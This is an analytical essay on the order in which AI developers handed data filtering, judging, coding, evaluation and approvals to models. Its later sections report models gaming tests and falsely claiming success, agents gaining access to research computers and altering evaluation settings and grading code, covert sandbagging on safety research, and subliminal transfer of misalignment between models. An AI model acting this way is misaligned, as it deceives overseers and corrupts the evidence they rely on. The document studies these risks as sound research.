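The production date for research code is the weakest, because Anthropic was merging some code by Claude before February 2025 but hasn't published when that began. For evaluation writing, the table uses the date of the first whole audits. A model graded some of Llama 2's answers in July 2023, but people had written the questions. The 2025 date for choosing experiments comes from a test of only part of that job, predicting which of two ideas would work better.

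### How closely the two orders agree

Kendall's tau measures how well two orderings match. It takes every possible pair of items and checks whether the same one comes first in both. Nine kinds of work make 36 pairs, so here

tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / 36

A value of 1 means the orders are identical, 0 means they have no relationship, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Work with no production date goes last.

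Four pairs disagree. AI feedback has an earlier demonstration than filtering but a later production date. The same is true of research code compared with red-teaming, research code compared with synthetic data, and red-teaming compared with synthetic data. Two pairs are ties, because synthetic data and evaluation writing share a demonstration date, and neither the choice of experiments nor approval has a production date. The other 30 pairs agree:

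tau = (30 − 4) / 36 = 0.72

Much of this apparently strong relationship comes from the two kinds of work that people have kept, the choice of experiments and approval. They appear in 15 of the pairs, and 14 of those agree because both come last on both lists. Without them, 16 of 21 pairs agree and 4 disagree, which gives a tau of 0.57. Randomly ordering the remaining seven items would give a tau at least that high about 5% of the time. Some agreement is expected even among these seven, because developers rarely use a method in production before somebody has shown that it works. Late demonstrations therefore tend to go with late production dates, whatever the reason for the delays.

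For general-purpose models alone, the relationship disappears. Six kinds of work have both a demonstration date and a production date, which makes 15 pairs. The two dates put 4 pairs in the same order and 8 in the opposite order, and 3 are ties, so tau is −4/15, or −0.27. Research code is the main reason, because it has the earliest demonstration date of the six but the second-latest production date.

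Correcting one doubtful date could reverse that result. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) describes coding assistants such as Copilot as already in large-scale use, citing a source from 2021. If engineers at a leading developer used such an assistant on their training code before March 2023, which seems likely, four of the disagreeing pairs would agree and tau would be +0.27.

The result also depends on which rows are included. Adding a tenth row for running experiments, with a demonstration in October 2023 and production use by early 2026, would raise the original result from 0.72 to 0.78, while dropping design search would lower it to 0.64. Nine hand-picked rows can't establish a general law. The dates support only a loose pattern, in which developers handed over filtering and judging early and have kept the choice of experiments and the final approvals. The order of the stages in between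 depends on which dates one accepts.

Handovers are hard to put in order partly because they take very different amounts of time. Synthetic data went from first demonstration to majority use in 18 months, while research code took almost five years. The LessWrong forum post *the low hanging fruit of ai self improvement* describes the kinds of work AI can help with as overlapping S-shaped curves, some of which start to rise only when models become more capable. This fits the dates better than a queue in which one stage finishes before the next begins.

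### Different developers, different gaps

If there were a natural order, separate companies should show it independently. The public record gives only a few dates for each company.

| Developer | Documented first uses, in order |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Filtering (2020), reward models (2022), general-purpose judge (March 2023) |
| Anthropic | Synthetic data (May 2023), research code (by February 2025), whole audits (May 2025) |
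| Google | Architecture search (2017), faster training operation found by a model (by May 2025) |
| Meta | Grading of evaluations (July 2023), filtering with a general-purpose model (April 2024), red-teaming (July 2024) |
| NVIDIA | Synthetic data and a model to score it (June 2024), design search (September 2024) |
| DeepSeek | Program-computed rewards (January 2025), practice tasks built by agents (December 2025) |
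| Moonshot | Rewritten web text, invented tasks and self-judging (all July 2025) |

The lists have few stages in common, so they can't confirm a common order. The stages they do share don't always come in the same order. Google had an architecture found by automated search years before language models wrote much training data, while NVIDIA's documents show the opposite order.

Chinese and open-weight developers (those that let anyone download their models) seem to copy the leaders' methods but not the order in which the leaders adopted them. Moonshot described three handovers in a single release. By then all three methods were public and capable models were available to carry them out, so it had little reason to adopt them one at a time. DeepSeek also departed from the route OpenAI had described for GPT-4 by using programs instead of judge models in most of its reasoning training. A follower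 can also benefit from a handover without repeating it, as NVIDIA did when it trained on text by other companies' models.

Moonshot may still have introduced its three methods months apart, since its report gives only the release date. Plans can't replace dated records of handovers. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) covers a map by 35 Chinese researchers of five levels of self-improving AI. The map classifies progress but doesn't date any company's handovers.

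The leading companies' current statements are too broad to fill the gaps. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it uses AI in nearly every part of the company, including training and evaluating future models. Google reports that it uses AI in almost all coding, technical design and research ideation, though "to different degrees depending on the task". Google's answer suggests that models already contribute to choosing research there, but it doesn't show how often their ideas are chosen.

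OpenAI and Anthropic also count different things, so their figures can't be compared directly. By November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Anthropic counts the agents doing research and engineering at any one time, which was about 30,000 in August.

### What forecasters expected

The most detailed early forecast comes from Owen's 2024 interviews. He interviewed eight researchers and engineers for an hour each about which parts of their work AI could take over. They expected AI to take over engineering before idea generation.

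| Forecast in 2024 | Work | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to automate | Writing prototypes, debugging, watching training runs | Claude writes most of Anthropic's code; OpenAI's agents complete 79% of monitoring tasks unaided |
| Unclear | Planning experiments in detail, making code efficient | Models match experts at planning experiments for a set problem; OpenAI's agents succeed at 25% of tasks on code for serving models |
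| Harder to automate | Choosing research directions, analysing results | People still choose directions; models do part of the analysis |

The interviewees got the order roughly right but were mostly too cautious about the pace. All eight thought that automation over the next five years would centre on implementation. Only two predicted that agents would be writing and running experiments from plain-language descriptions by then, but agents were doing so in about two years. One interviewee had called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit.

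The forecast also leaves out the earliest handovers. Only two interviewees singled out creating or selecting data as promising, although developers had already passed much of that work to models. Owen's introduction mentions synthetic data and supervision by models as existing contributions. "Engineering before ideas" therefore describes only the order in which models took over researchers' own jobs. Elsewhere in the pipeline, models were sorting web pages and scoring answers years before they wrote much of the code.

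The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, reached a similar order at a July 2025 workshop. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, set it out as a ladder with four rungs:

1. software and hardware engineering
2. conducting experiments
3. ideation, which includes proposing experiments and drawing lessons from them
4. strategy and leadership

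Each rung includes work from different stages of the pipeline, so engineering covers the code for filtering as well as the code for training. The record since then fits the ladder. Models write most of Anthropic's code, look after many experiments and propose some of them, but there is no documented case of them setting strategy. Toner and colleagues suggest using the time between rungs to help estimate when AI will reach the top one. The first demonstrations of coding and of running experiments were 27 months apart, and the first documented production uses were about a year apart, but two intervals with uncertain end dates are too few to extrapolate from. Toner and colleagues also warn that there may be little sign of progress on the highest rung until shortly before full automation.

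*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The interviewees expected agents to become more capable first at coding, then at mathematics and eventually at AI development. The order has held so far, since agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem while people still direct AI development. But the first step was easy to predict because models were already writing a good deal of code when the interviews took place.

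AI 2027, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, predicted "superhuman coders" in March 2027 and had AI take over the rest of AI research after that. According to Epoch AI, the coding forecast extended a trend METR measured in the length of tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI objects that METR's tasks leave out much of real research, such as coordinating five projects at once without a clear criterion for success. Mowshowitz reads METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic as putting progress several months ahead of the scenario, but METR's range is wide enough that progress could be on schedule or behind. A speed-up does not show whether AI takes over coding or research judgement first, and the scenario's main dates are still in the future.

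Larger surveys have predicted the timing less accurately. In a 2023 survey of almost 3,000 AI researchers, described in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could download and fine-tune an open language model on its own by 2028. Agents could do comparable work by 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, describes FrontierML, a benchmark of 21 machine-learning tasks in which an agent gets twelve hours and up to $200 for data and training. In 28% of attempts, agents trained a new model from scratch or added newly trained parts to an existing one.

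Researchers also disagree about when AI research will be automated relative to other occupations. According to Owen, respondents in the same survey series agreed that it was among the hardest to automate fully. Chan, Winter and colleagues think it may be automated before most other work, because it is digital, has many clear measures of success, and takes place inside companies that keep detailed records of it. No company has fully automated AI research, so the question remains open.

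### Are ideas really the last obstacle?

If engineering is handed over before ideas, agents should be able to carry out a good idea once they have one. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents can complete the whole process. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a new post-training method. The target was a method that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

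GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but 15% when scores were compared after similar amounts of time, because its method slowed training down. The method also seemed to copy earlier work. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People would have had to check every result before relying on it.

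Owen and Bye then tested newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data, and gave Fable 5 the paper itself. None matched the original result. Fable 5 failed even when given the paper, so coming up with ideas was not its only difficulty. This complicates the forecasts' division between having ideas and carrying them out. Carrying out an idea requires writing code that runs, but also working out why an experiment gives poor results and keeping going. Fable 5.1, for example, abandoned the human method after several negative results.

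This was a single task, and another test had a different result for engineering. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents that had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without human help, but the overall conclusion was that agents can't yet do open-ended research. The results may differ on engineering because the target in Owen and Bye's test needed more careful tuning. Both are consistent with models taking over coding well before whole research projects, but they differ on how much of the remaining difficulty lies in ideas rather than engineering.

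Records from an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible offer some further evidence. *an apple picking model for ai r and d* notes that human researchers cut the time by 21% in October 2024, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, with a new training method. Four recent improvements are credited partly to AI systems. The comparison slightly favours people because they worked on the problem when large gains were easier to find.

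### An order within each stage

The order may instead be consistent within each stage, with models first doing the work, then checking it, and later making the decisions. Pistillo and colleagues see this pattern across the leading companies, and research code fits it well. Models wrote code first, and by May 2026 staff were increasingly using AI to write the tests and check the code too, according to Clark's *Import AI 455* (2026). At Google, AI writes over 75% of production code, but only 11.9% of proposed code changes involve little human interaction, according to Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026). These figures are second-hand, but they suggest that people at Google are still involved in most of the changes that AI writes.

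The best figures on review concern monitoring for misbehaviour. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, which is at most one in a million of all transcripts. At OpenAI, between 0.001% and 0.01% of agents' coding sessions go on to further review. The percentages were bound to be tiny at such volumes. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that there is little public data on who checks the quality of the work.

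Elsewhere, review was often handed over together with execution or before it. DeepMind's red-teaming experiment and NVIDIA's synthetic data both used a second model to check the results from the start. In evaluation, review came first, as Meta had a model grade answers almost two years before Anthropic reported using one to run whole audits. AI feedback can't follow the pattern of execution before review, because judging answers is the work of that stage.

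The claim that decisions are handed over last has more support. The *Technical primer*, a November 2026 overview from the UK's AI Security Institute, says that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. No leading developer has documented letting a model make the final decision on a release.

People have handed over decisions to models roughly in order of consequence, starting with the least consequential. For years, models have filtered training data, deciding billions of times whether to include a page. In Anthropic's project on supervising stronger models, people chose the problem, and agents then chose every experiment. People still choose the problems and approve releases.

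### The hard cases

Design search doesn't fit easily into either order. By 2012 a program was choosing which settings to try next, nine years before Codex wrote short Python functions. People wrote the code while the program picked the experiments, the opposite of handing over engineering before ideas. The handover also partly reversed after 2020, when people took back much of the work for the largest models.

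In the early searches, people listed the options and defined success, so it is fair to say that the program made no real decisions. But by the same reasoning, Anthropic's agents would have made none either, since people chose their problem and wrote the scoring rules. If every choice that a model takes over counts as execution, the claim that decisions are handed over last is true by definition.

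The table omits rewards computed by ordinary programs because those programs aren't models, but they also removed people from the judging of mathematics and code. Judging also went back and forth between models and programs. DeepSeek replaced judge models with programs, and judge models later returned with the use of rubrics.

By December 2025, DeepSeek had agents writing some of the programs that check answers. An agent writes the program once, and the program then applies the same test to every answer. A mistake in it can therefore affect thousands of scores, whereas a mistaken verdict by a judge model affects one. A count of who or what scores each answer would miss the agents' role, because a program does the scoring.

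In FrontierML, a single agent finds the data, chooses the architecture, trains the model and evaluates it in one session. A developer that delegated real training projects this way would hand over several stages at once, so those handovers would have no order.

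## What determines the order

Cost may explain much of the loose pattern in the dates, in which developers handed over filtering and judging early and kept the approvals. Suppose a stage consists of *N* similar items, such as pages to label or training runs to approve. Handing them to a model saves money if

*N* × (*h* − *m* − *v* − (1 − *d*)*eL*) > setup cost

Here *h* is the cost per item when a person does the work, *m* is the cost when a model does it, and *v* is the cost of checking the model's work. The extra error rate, *e*, is how much more often the model makes a mistake than a person does. Checking catches a share *d* of those extra mistakes, and each one that gets through costs *L*. The table gives the saving per item for two cases with invented numbers.

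| | Labelling a web page | Approving a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Person's cost (*h*) | $0.50 | $50,000 |
| Model's cost (*m*) | $0.002 | $100 |
| Checking cost (*v*) | $0 | $0 |
| Extra error rate (*e*) | 10% | 2% |
| Share of errors caught (*d*) | 0% | 50% |
| Loss per uncaught error (*L*) | $0.05 | $100 million |
| Saving per item | $0.493 | −$950,100 |

Over 500,000 pages, the model saves about $246,500, so the handover saves money unless setup costs more than that. The wrong labels cost only $2,500 in total. The saving is somewhat artificial, though, because nobody would pay 50 cents to avoid a 5-cent mistake. Without a model, a developer would use a crude rule, as Google did for C4.

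Having the model approve the training run saves $49,900 in staff time but adds an expected loss of $1 million. People keep the job of approval until *e* falls to about 0.1% and the company knows that it has. The company would need about 3,000 approvals in a row without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. A large training run can last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, so no company will soon have a record that long.

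### Ease of checking

A popular explanation is that models first take over whatever is easiest to check. The usual terms, "crisp" and "fuzzy", come from Jan Leike's essay "Crisp and Fuzzy Tasks", published on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, in November 2024. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines a crisp task as one where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, such as writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, like deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. In others, human judgement is systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues include steering a body of research among these.

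Jason Wei, an AI researcher, argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking should matter so much because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A model therefore learns fastest where everyone agrees on what a good answer is and a program can check many answers in seconds. The score should also follow quality closely and rank answers, instead of only passing or failing them. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to verify.

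In production, models took over filtering and judging years before they wrote much of the code, even though there is no answer key for a good web page and InstructGPT's contractors often disagreed about which answer was better. By this account, code should have gone first and filtering much later.

The explanation works better if developers check a whole batch at once. A developer may not be able to tell whether a filter was right about a particular page, but it can train a small model on the filtered text and see whether the model improves. The same approach works for synthetic data, but not for the decision to release a model, because there is only one decision to check.

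How easily a task can be checked also depends on how much work people do beforehand. Wei points out that an answer key or a good set of tests can make a tedious check trivial. In the cost rule, this work raises the setup cost and lowers *v*. Rubrics similarly made it easier to check answers to questions without a single right answer, which extended the use of judge models to medicine and science.

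A commenter on the LessWrong post *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* distinguishes tasks that are expensive to verify from those that are hard to verify for other reasons, and expects AI to take over the expensive ones much sooner. This fits the rule. An expensive check has a high *v*, which a company can pay if the result is valuable enough, but when nobody knows how to recognise a mistake, *d* stays low however much the company spends. Choosing a research direction seems to be the second kind of task. Leike's later essay *Alignment is not solved* says that Anthropic's alignment researchers made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025.

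Even code is harder to check than it looks. Bowkis and colleagues cite evaluations with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. If a developer's tests accept code that cheats, *d* is lower than the developer thinks.

### Volume and the cost of mistakes

The volume of work in each stage predicts well which stages are handed over first and last. Developers have billions of pages to filter and hundreds of thousands of answers to score, but very few releases to approve. Volume is less useful for predicting the order of the stages in between. DeepMind's chatbot answered half a million automated attack questions in 2022, but the first documented production use of automated red-teaming came two years later. Programs took over design search by 2012, even though a search involved far fewer trials than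 the number of pages a filter processes.

Volume is also partly a result of the handover. Developers score the whole web because small models made it cheap. In the cost rule, a large *N* spreads the setup cost over more items, but it can't turn a loss on each item into a saving. A company that approved ten training runs with the model in the table would lose ten times as much.

The idea that developers hand over low-stakes work first also fits the first and last stages, because one badly judged page does almost no harm and a bad release can do a great deal. It doesn't fit AI feedback. A flaw in a judge model can affect everything the new model learns, yet OpenAI relied on a reward model as early as InstructGPT.

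The cost rule doesn't capture this risk well because it treats mistakes as independent. The 50,000 wrong labels in the first example may well cost only 5 cents each if they are scattered at random. But if they remove most of the news articles, the model will have little information about current events, and the loss could be far greater. Bowkis and colleagues expect such correlated mistakes to be more common when AI agents do the research, because the agents share weights and training data.

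They also expect the remaining mistakes to become harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Suppose a better model lowers *e* from 2% to 1%, but reviewers now catch none of its mistakes instead of half. The rate of uncaught mistakes, (1 − *d*)*e*, is still 1%, so the company is no safer. A lower error rate alone is therefore a poor reason to hand over an important decision.

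### The cost of each trial

Some work gives feedback quickly and with little compute, while other work occupies thousands of chips for months. Karpathy's autoresearch agent got about 100 results a night, whereas a team training full-size models one after another, at three months per run, would get four a year.

The cost of trials best explains why people took back part of design search once a single run cost millions of dollars, which sharply raised *v* in the cost rule. It also explains why a faster matrix operation reached Gemini's training before any documented architecture designed by a language model did. Testing such an architecture would have required a training run.

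How long a trial takes is a better guide to which part of a stage is handed over first than to the order of the stages. Unit tests and attacks on a chatbot both take seconds, yet code and red-teaming reached production fairly late.

### The arrival of the needed ability

Perhaps developers simply hand over each kind of work once a model can do it. Toner and colleagues report that researchers at CSET's workshop described a similar pattern, in which each new generation of models takes on tasks that previously needed people.

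For research code, models' ability explains the long wait between demonstration and production better than ease of checking does, because code was just as easy to test in 2021. Codex could write short functions that year, but changing real training software takes hours of connected work. Anthropic reports that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from almost nothing to over 80% during roughly the same period.

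Whether models can choose experiments is harder to judge. According to *Alignment is not solved*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed the brainstorming interview that Anthropic's alignment team gives job candidates. In TasteVal, later models designed experiments more efficiently than experts did. However, no developer has documented handing over the choice of experiments for a released model.

Models may be worse at choosing the next step than such results suggest. Mythos Preview suggested a better step than the researcher 64% of the time, but those were moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Anthropic also tested models on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Globaia, summarising METR's assessment of Anthropic, says that AI still needs people's help to make major contributions to the most important parts of model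 training, though researchers described "signs of life".

AI models may also gain many abilities at once. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI improves in "crashing waves", with sudden gains on a few tasks, or in "rising tides" that lift many tasks together. They used more than 17,000 evaluations by workers, covering over 3,000 text-based tasks from ordinary jobs, and found little evidence of crashing waves. If AI research is similar, ability alone would not produce a sharp order, and costs would determine which of the newly possible handovers happened first. The finding may not apply to AI research, though, because building models is an unusual job and developers train their models specifically for parts of it.

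### Coding tools and promises

Coding tools are valuable products, so companies have a reason to improve them besides using them in their own research. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and Claude's share of the company's code rose rapidly after the product launched. Toner and colleagues add that developers naturally test and adapt models on building AI, the work developers know best.

Commercial value helps explain the pace of the coding handover after 2025, but not the order of the stages. Nobody was buying web filters or reward models when OpenAI handed over those stages. Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, was available in 2021, yet AI coding took years to reach majority use. The effect of commercial value is also hard to separate from that of ease of checking, because automatic tests help developers train coding models and help customers trust the models' work.

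Companies' promises to keep people in charge could explain why approval comes last, but the promises are vague. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but hasn't said which ones. They also report that leading companies expect AI agents to develop their successors without people by 2027 or 2028, which would be hard to reconcile with a lasting promise. The cost rule already favours human approval, so the promises haven't really been tested. They would be if a company could save money by handing over an approval and declined to do so.

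Ability and checking costs best explain the coding handover, while volume and the cost of mistakes best explain which kinds of work come first and last. The cost rule can accommodate all of these, but this is weak evidence for it, because the rule has eight quantities and the table of dates has only nine kinds of work. Companies publish hardly any of the quantities, so values could be chosen to fit almost any order.

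### Pressure on the stages people still hold

Each handover changes the case for the next one, because the work that people still do increasingly delays everything else. The formula for the gain from faster coding, known as Amdahl's law, also applies to the whole pipeline. However fast the models become, the total time can't fall below the time people need for their share. The table assumes that models work 20 times as fast as people, and it measures the automated share by the time that work took before it was automated.

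| Share of work automated | Total speed-up | Share of the new total time that human work takes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 95% |
| 90% | 6.9 | 69% |
| 95% | 10.3 | 51% |
| 99% | 16.8 | 17% |
| 100% | 20 | 0% |

If AI makes automated work 20 times faster, raising the automated share from 90% to 95% lifts the overall speed-up from 6.9 to 10.3 times, a bigger gain than automating the first half of the work. *Alignment is not solved* says that decisions based on research taste take up a very small fraction of the time spent on alignment research. If that fraction is 5%, those decisions will take up about half the time once everything else is 20 times faster.

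Anthropic has already run into this problem. As its staff merged more code, human review became a new bottleneck, and Claude now helps employees generate far more ideas than the company can pursue. Pistillo and colleagues quote another Anthropic report, which found that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. Without the waiting, a session would finish in a fifth of the time. Some of the waiting may happen overnight or during lunch breaks, though, so the figure doesn't measure how much faster research would go.

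An invented example shows why a company would then hand over the reviewing too. A person charges $200 to write a code change. A model charges $5, but 10% more of its changes contain a bug, and each uncaught bug costs $1,000. With a human reviewer who charges $80 and catches 80% of the extra bugs, the company saves $95 per change. With a model that reviews for $1 and catches 70%, it saves $164, even though 50% more of the extra bugs get through.

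Competition can also make a company hand over approvals before models are good enough. Suppose that waiting for a committee to approve the training run in the first table costs the company $1 million because a rival gets ahead. The human decision would then cost $1.05 million instead of $50,000, so handing it over would save $49,900, even though the model still has a 2% extra error rate. A company acting in its own interest counts only its own losses in *L*. Pistillo and colleagues warn that the public may bear the consequences of these handovers. If so, a company would hand over approvals earlier than the public would want.

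### If computing power is the limit

All this assumes that people's time limits the pace of research. Many researchers think computing power matters more, because most ideas have to be tested in experiments, which need chips. Pistillo and colleagues cite an interview in which the researcher Noam Brown discusses a hypothetical company that employs "all the most brilliant people in the world" but has a hundredth of the computing power. Such a company would probably make less progress than companies do today.

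The disagreement is partly about how much faster labour speeds up progress when computing power stays fixed. A simple model is

progress = labour^*a*

where 1 is today's level of each and a smaller *a* means that computing power is a tighter limit. Anthropic has estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the speed-up in labour it had observed. Redwood Research doubts this and believes that a speed-up of about 40 times would far more than double progress. Its own estimate for a doubling is 5 times, and by its reading, a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about 8 times.

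| Labour speed-up needed to double progress | *a* | Progress if all labour is 10.3 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 0.43 | 2.7 times |
| 8 times | 0.33 | 2.2 times |
| 40 times | 0.19 | 1.5 times |

In all three cases, the gain is much smaller than Amdahl's law alone would suggest. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. Computing power limits progress severely if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, but much less if researchers can learn enough from small experiments, as scaling laws sometimes allow. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that AI assistance can speed up progress somewhat without such growth.

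A shortage of chips would weaken the case for handovers that only save staff time, but it would strengthen the case for letting models choose experiments as soon as they choose better than people, because good choices save chip time. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best experts' scores in TasteVal with less than half the computing power. If it did the same on real research, a company short of chips would have a strong reason to let it choose the experiments.

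*Alignment is not solved* suggests making up for models' weak research taste by letting them try many ideas and keeping the interesting results. That would take more computing power, so it suits a company with chips to spare. Running the agents also takes chips, which leaves fewer for their experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that a leading developer's chips could one day support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, but that would leave very little computing power for their experiments.

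### Whether publication creates the order

Some of the apparent order may reflect what researchers and companies choose to publish. *Benchmarking real work*, a LessWrong post, argues that benchmarks such as HCAST, a set of long computer tasks, include too few fuzzy tasks because these are hard to grade. A model might be able to do fuzzy work for years before anyone publishes a convincing demonstration. This would make ease of checking seem to affect the order more than it does.

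Production dates have a different bias, towards stages that developers automated while they still published freely. OpenAI described GPT-3's data filter in detail in 2020 but withheld GPT-4's architecture in 2023. If a leading developer handed architecture design over to AI models in 2024, there may be no public record of it. Toner and colleagues complain that outsiders depend on "patchy, voluntary releases of information".

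Companies that sell coding tools also have a reason to advertise how much of their own code those tools write. The handover of research coding is the only recent one with a regularly updated company-wide figure. The commercial value of coding may therefore have affected the evidence about the order more than the order itself.

Publication bias is a less convincing explanation for why approvals come last. Anthropic's automation index found no fully autonomous work, and OpenAI says that people still make its final decisions. Unless both accounts are misleading, people have kept these decisions. The lack of documented cases would be weak evidence by itself, because a company that let a model approve a training run would have little reason to announce it.

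## Which handovers most affect human oversight

People can keep every final decision and still lose oversight, because they rely on data, code and test results that models increasingly produce. A model that grades safety tests badly can leave a company confident about a successor it shouldn't release, whereas bad filtering of web pages makes the successor a little worse at something, which a benchmark may reveal.

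### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues, most of them at GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, describe the problem as a difference:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Automation affects both how much oversight a company needs and how much it achieves. A company needs more oversight when agents produce more code and experiments, when they make more mistakes than people did, or when faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. It needs less if agents make fewer mistakes. How much oversight it achieves depends partly on the expertise, staff time and tools it has available, but a company may leave these unused to save money or through neglect.

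Suppose a team's weekly output needs 100 hours of checking and the team does 80, leaving a gap of 20 hours. It then brings in agents that quadruple its output but make half as many mistakes per piece of work, so each piece needs half as much checking. The output now needs 200 hours of checking. If the engineers spend all of the 60 hours they save on coding on checking instead, they reach 140 hours, and the gap still triples to 60. If they use the saved time to start new projects, the gap is larger.

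Hours are a crude unit, since an hour from someone who knows the code well is worth more than an hour from someone who doesn't. Chan and colleagues don't quantify how much oversight is needed, because people disagree about how much speed to give up for it. They consider only what raises or lowers the amount needed. A company can therefore use the gap to compare one handover with another, but not to decide how much oversight is enough.

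Engineers who stop writing code may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects some evidence that this is happening. In experiments by Shen and Tamkin, developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well than those who learned it without, and on average they saved no significant time. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, says he barely looks at raw code any more. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore". The experiments involved people learning something new, and the remarks are anecdotes, so none of this measures how much knowledge the companies have lost.

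### Four questions about each stage

Four questions help to compare the stages:

- Does the stage shape the successor's behaviour?
- Does it produce the evidence that people rely on?
- Would an error show later?
- Does a similar model check the work?

If a stage that shapes behaviour has a fault, the fault can pass from one generation of models to the next, and a fault in a stage that produces evidence can hide problems that arise anywhere else in the pipeline. Either fault is less serious if it is discovered later, or if the checker is unlikely to make the same mistake.

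### What a successor inherits

Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as those models build their successors. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle". In their account, a misaligned model influences its successor's training and interferes with the tests that would reveal this influence, so the successor is more capable but has the same fault.

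For this to happen, the fault has to get from one model into the other. The most obvious route is the content of the training data. If a model writes examples with a political slant, its successor learns the slant, but a person or a filter can at least look for it. In *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found a route that is much harder to see. Their basic experiment had four steps:

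1. They told a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls. This copy was the teacher.
2. The teacher continued lists of numbers, and a program discarded any reply that contained anything else.
3. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal.

The student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. In a more worrying version, the teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Although the researchers also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, the student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students of a normal teacher.

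The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models, meaning the models that developers start from before this kind of training. A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change Δ. Let *J* be the table of how much each output moves when each weight moves. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student takes one small step towards imitating those outputs, its weights move in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

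Δᵀ(*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = |*J*Δ|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, even if the training text is about something unrelated. If the student has different starting weights, it has a different *J*, and the guarantee no longer holds. The proof covers only one small step, but the experiments show that the effect can persist through a full round of training.

Hidden transfer is unlikely when a developer pretrains a successor from new random weights, because the successor has a different starting point. The risk is greatest when versions of one base model write training data for each other, as in Constitutional AI, where a model learns from answers that another version revised. Outsiders often can't tell which of a company's models share a base. The experiments are also weaker evidence about judge models, which can pass on a preference more simply, by rewarding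 it.

### The evidence people rely on

Evaluations and research results affect a successor mostly by shaping what people believe about it. OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026 five of its agents gained access to the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and obtained private grading code. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell whether the model improved or the test was altered. OpenAI found these changes, which is mildly reassuring, but it could not have disclosed any it missed.

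The evidence can also be misleading when nobody alters the test. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without admitting it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference. The drop coincided with ethical doubts about the tasks, and OpenAI thinks it would arguably have been right to refuse many of them openly.

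A refusal would also have been less harmful to oversight, because researchers would have known that nobody had done the work. After a half-hearted attempt, they may conclude that the safety method doesn't work and abandon it. OpenAI could measure the gap because it had built two versions of each task, which ordinary research projects don't do. Its automatic monitors mostly missed the behaviour, but staff had seen the model drop working solutions and invent obstacles. This is a good argument for keeping people closely involved in safety research in particular.

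Tests of finished models have a related weakness, since models that recognise a test may behave better during it.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

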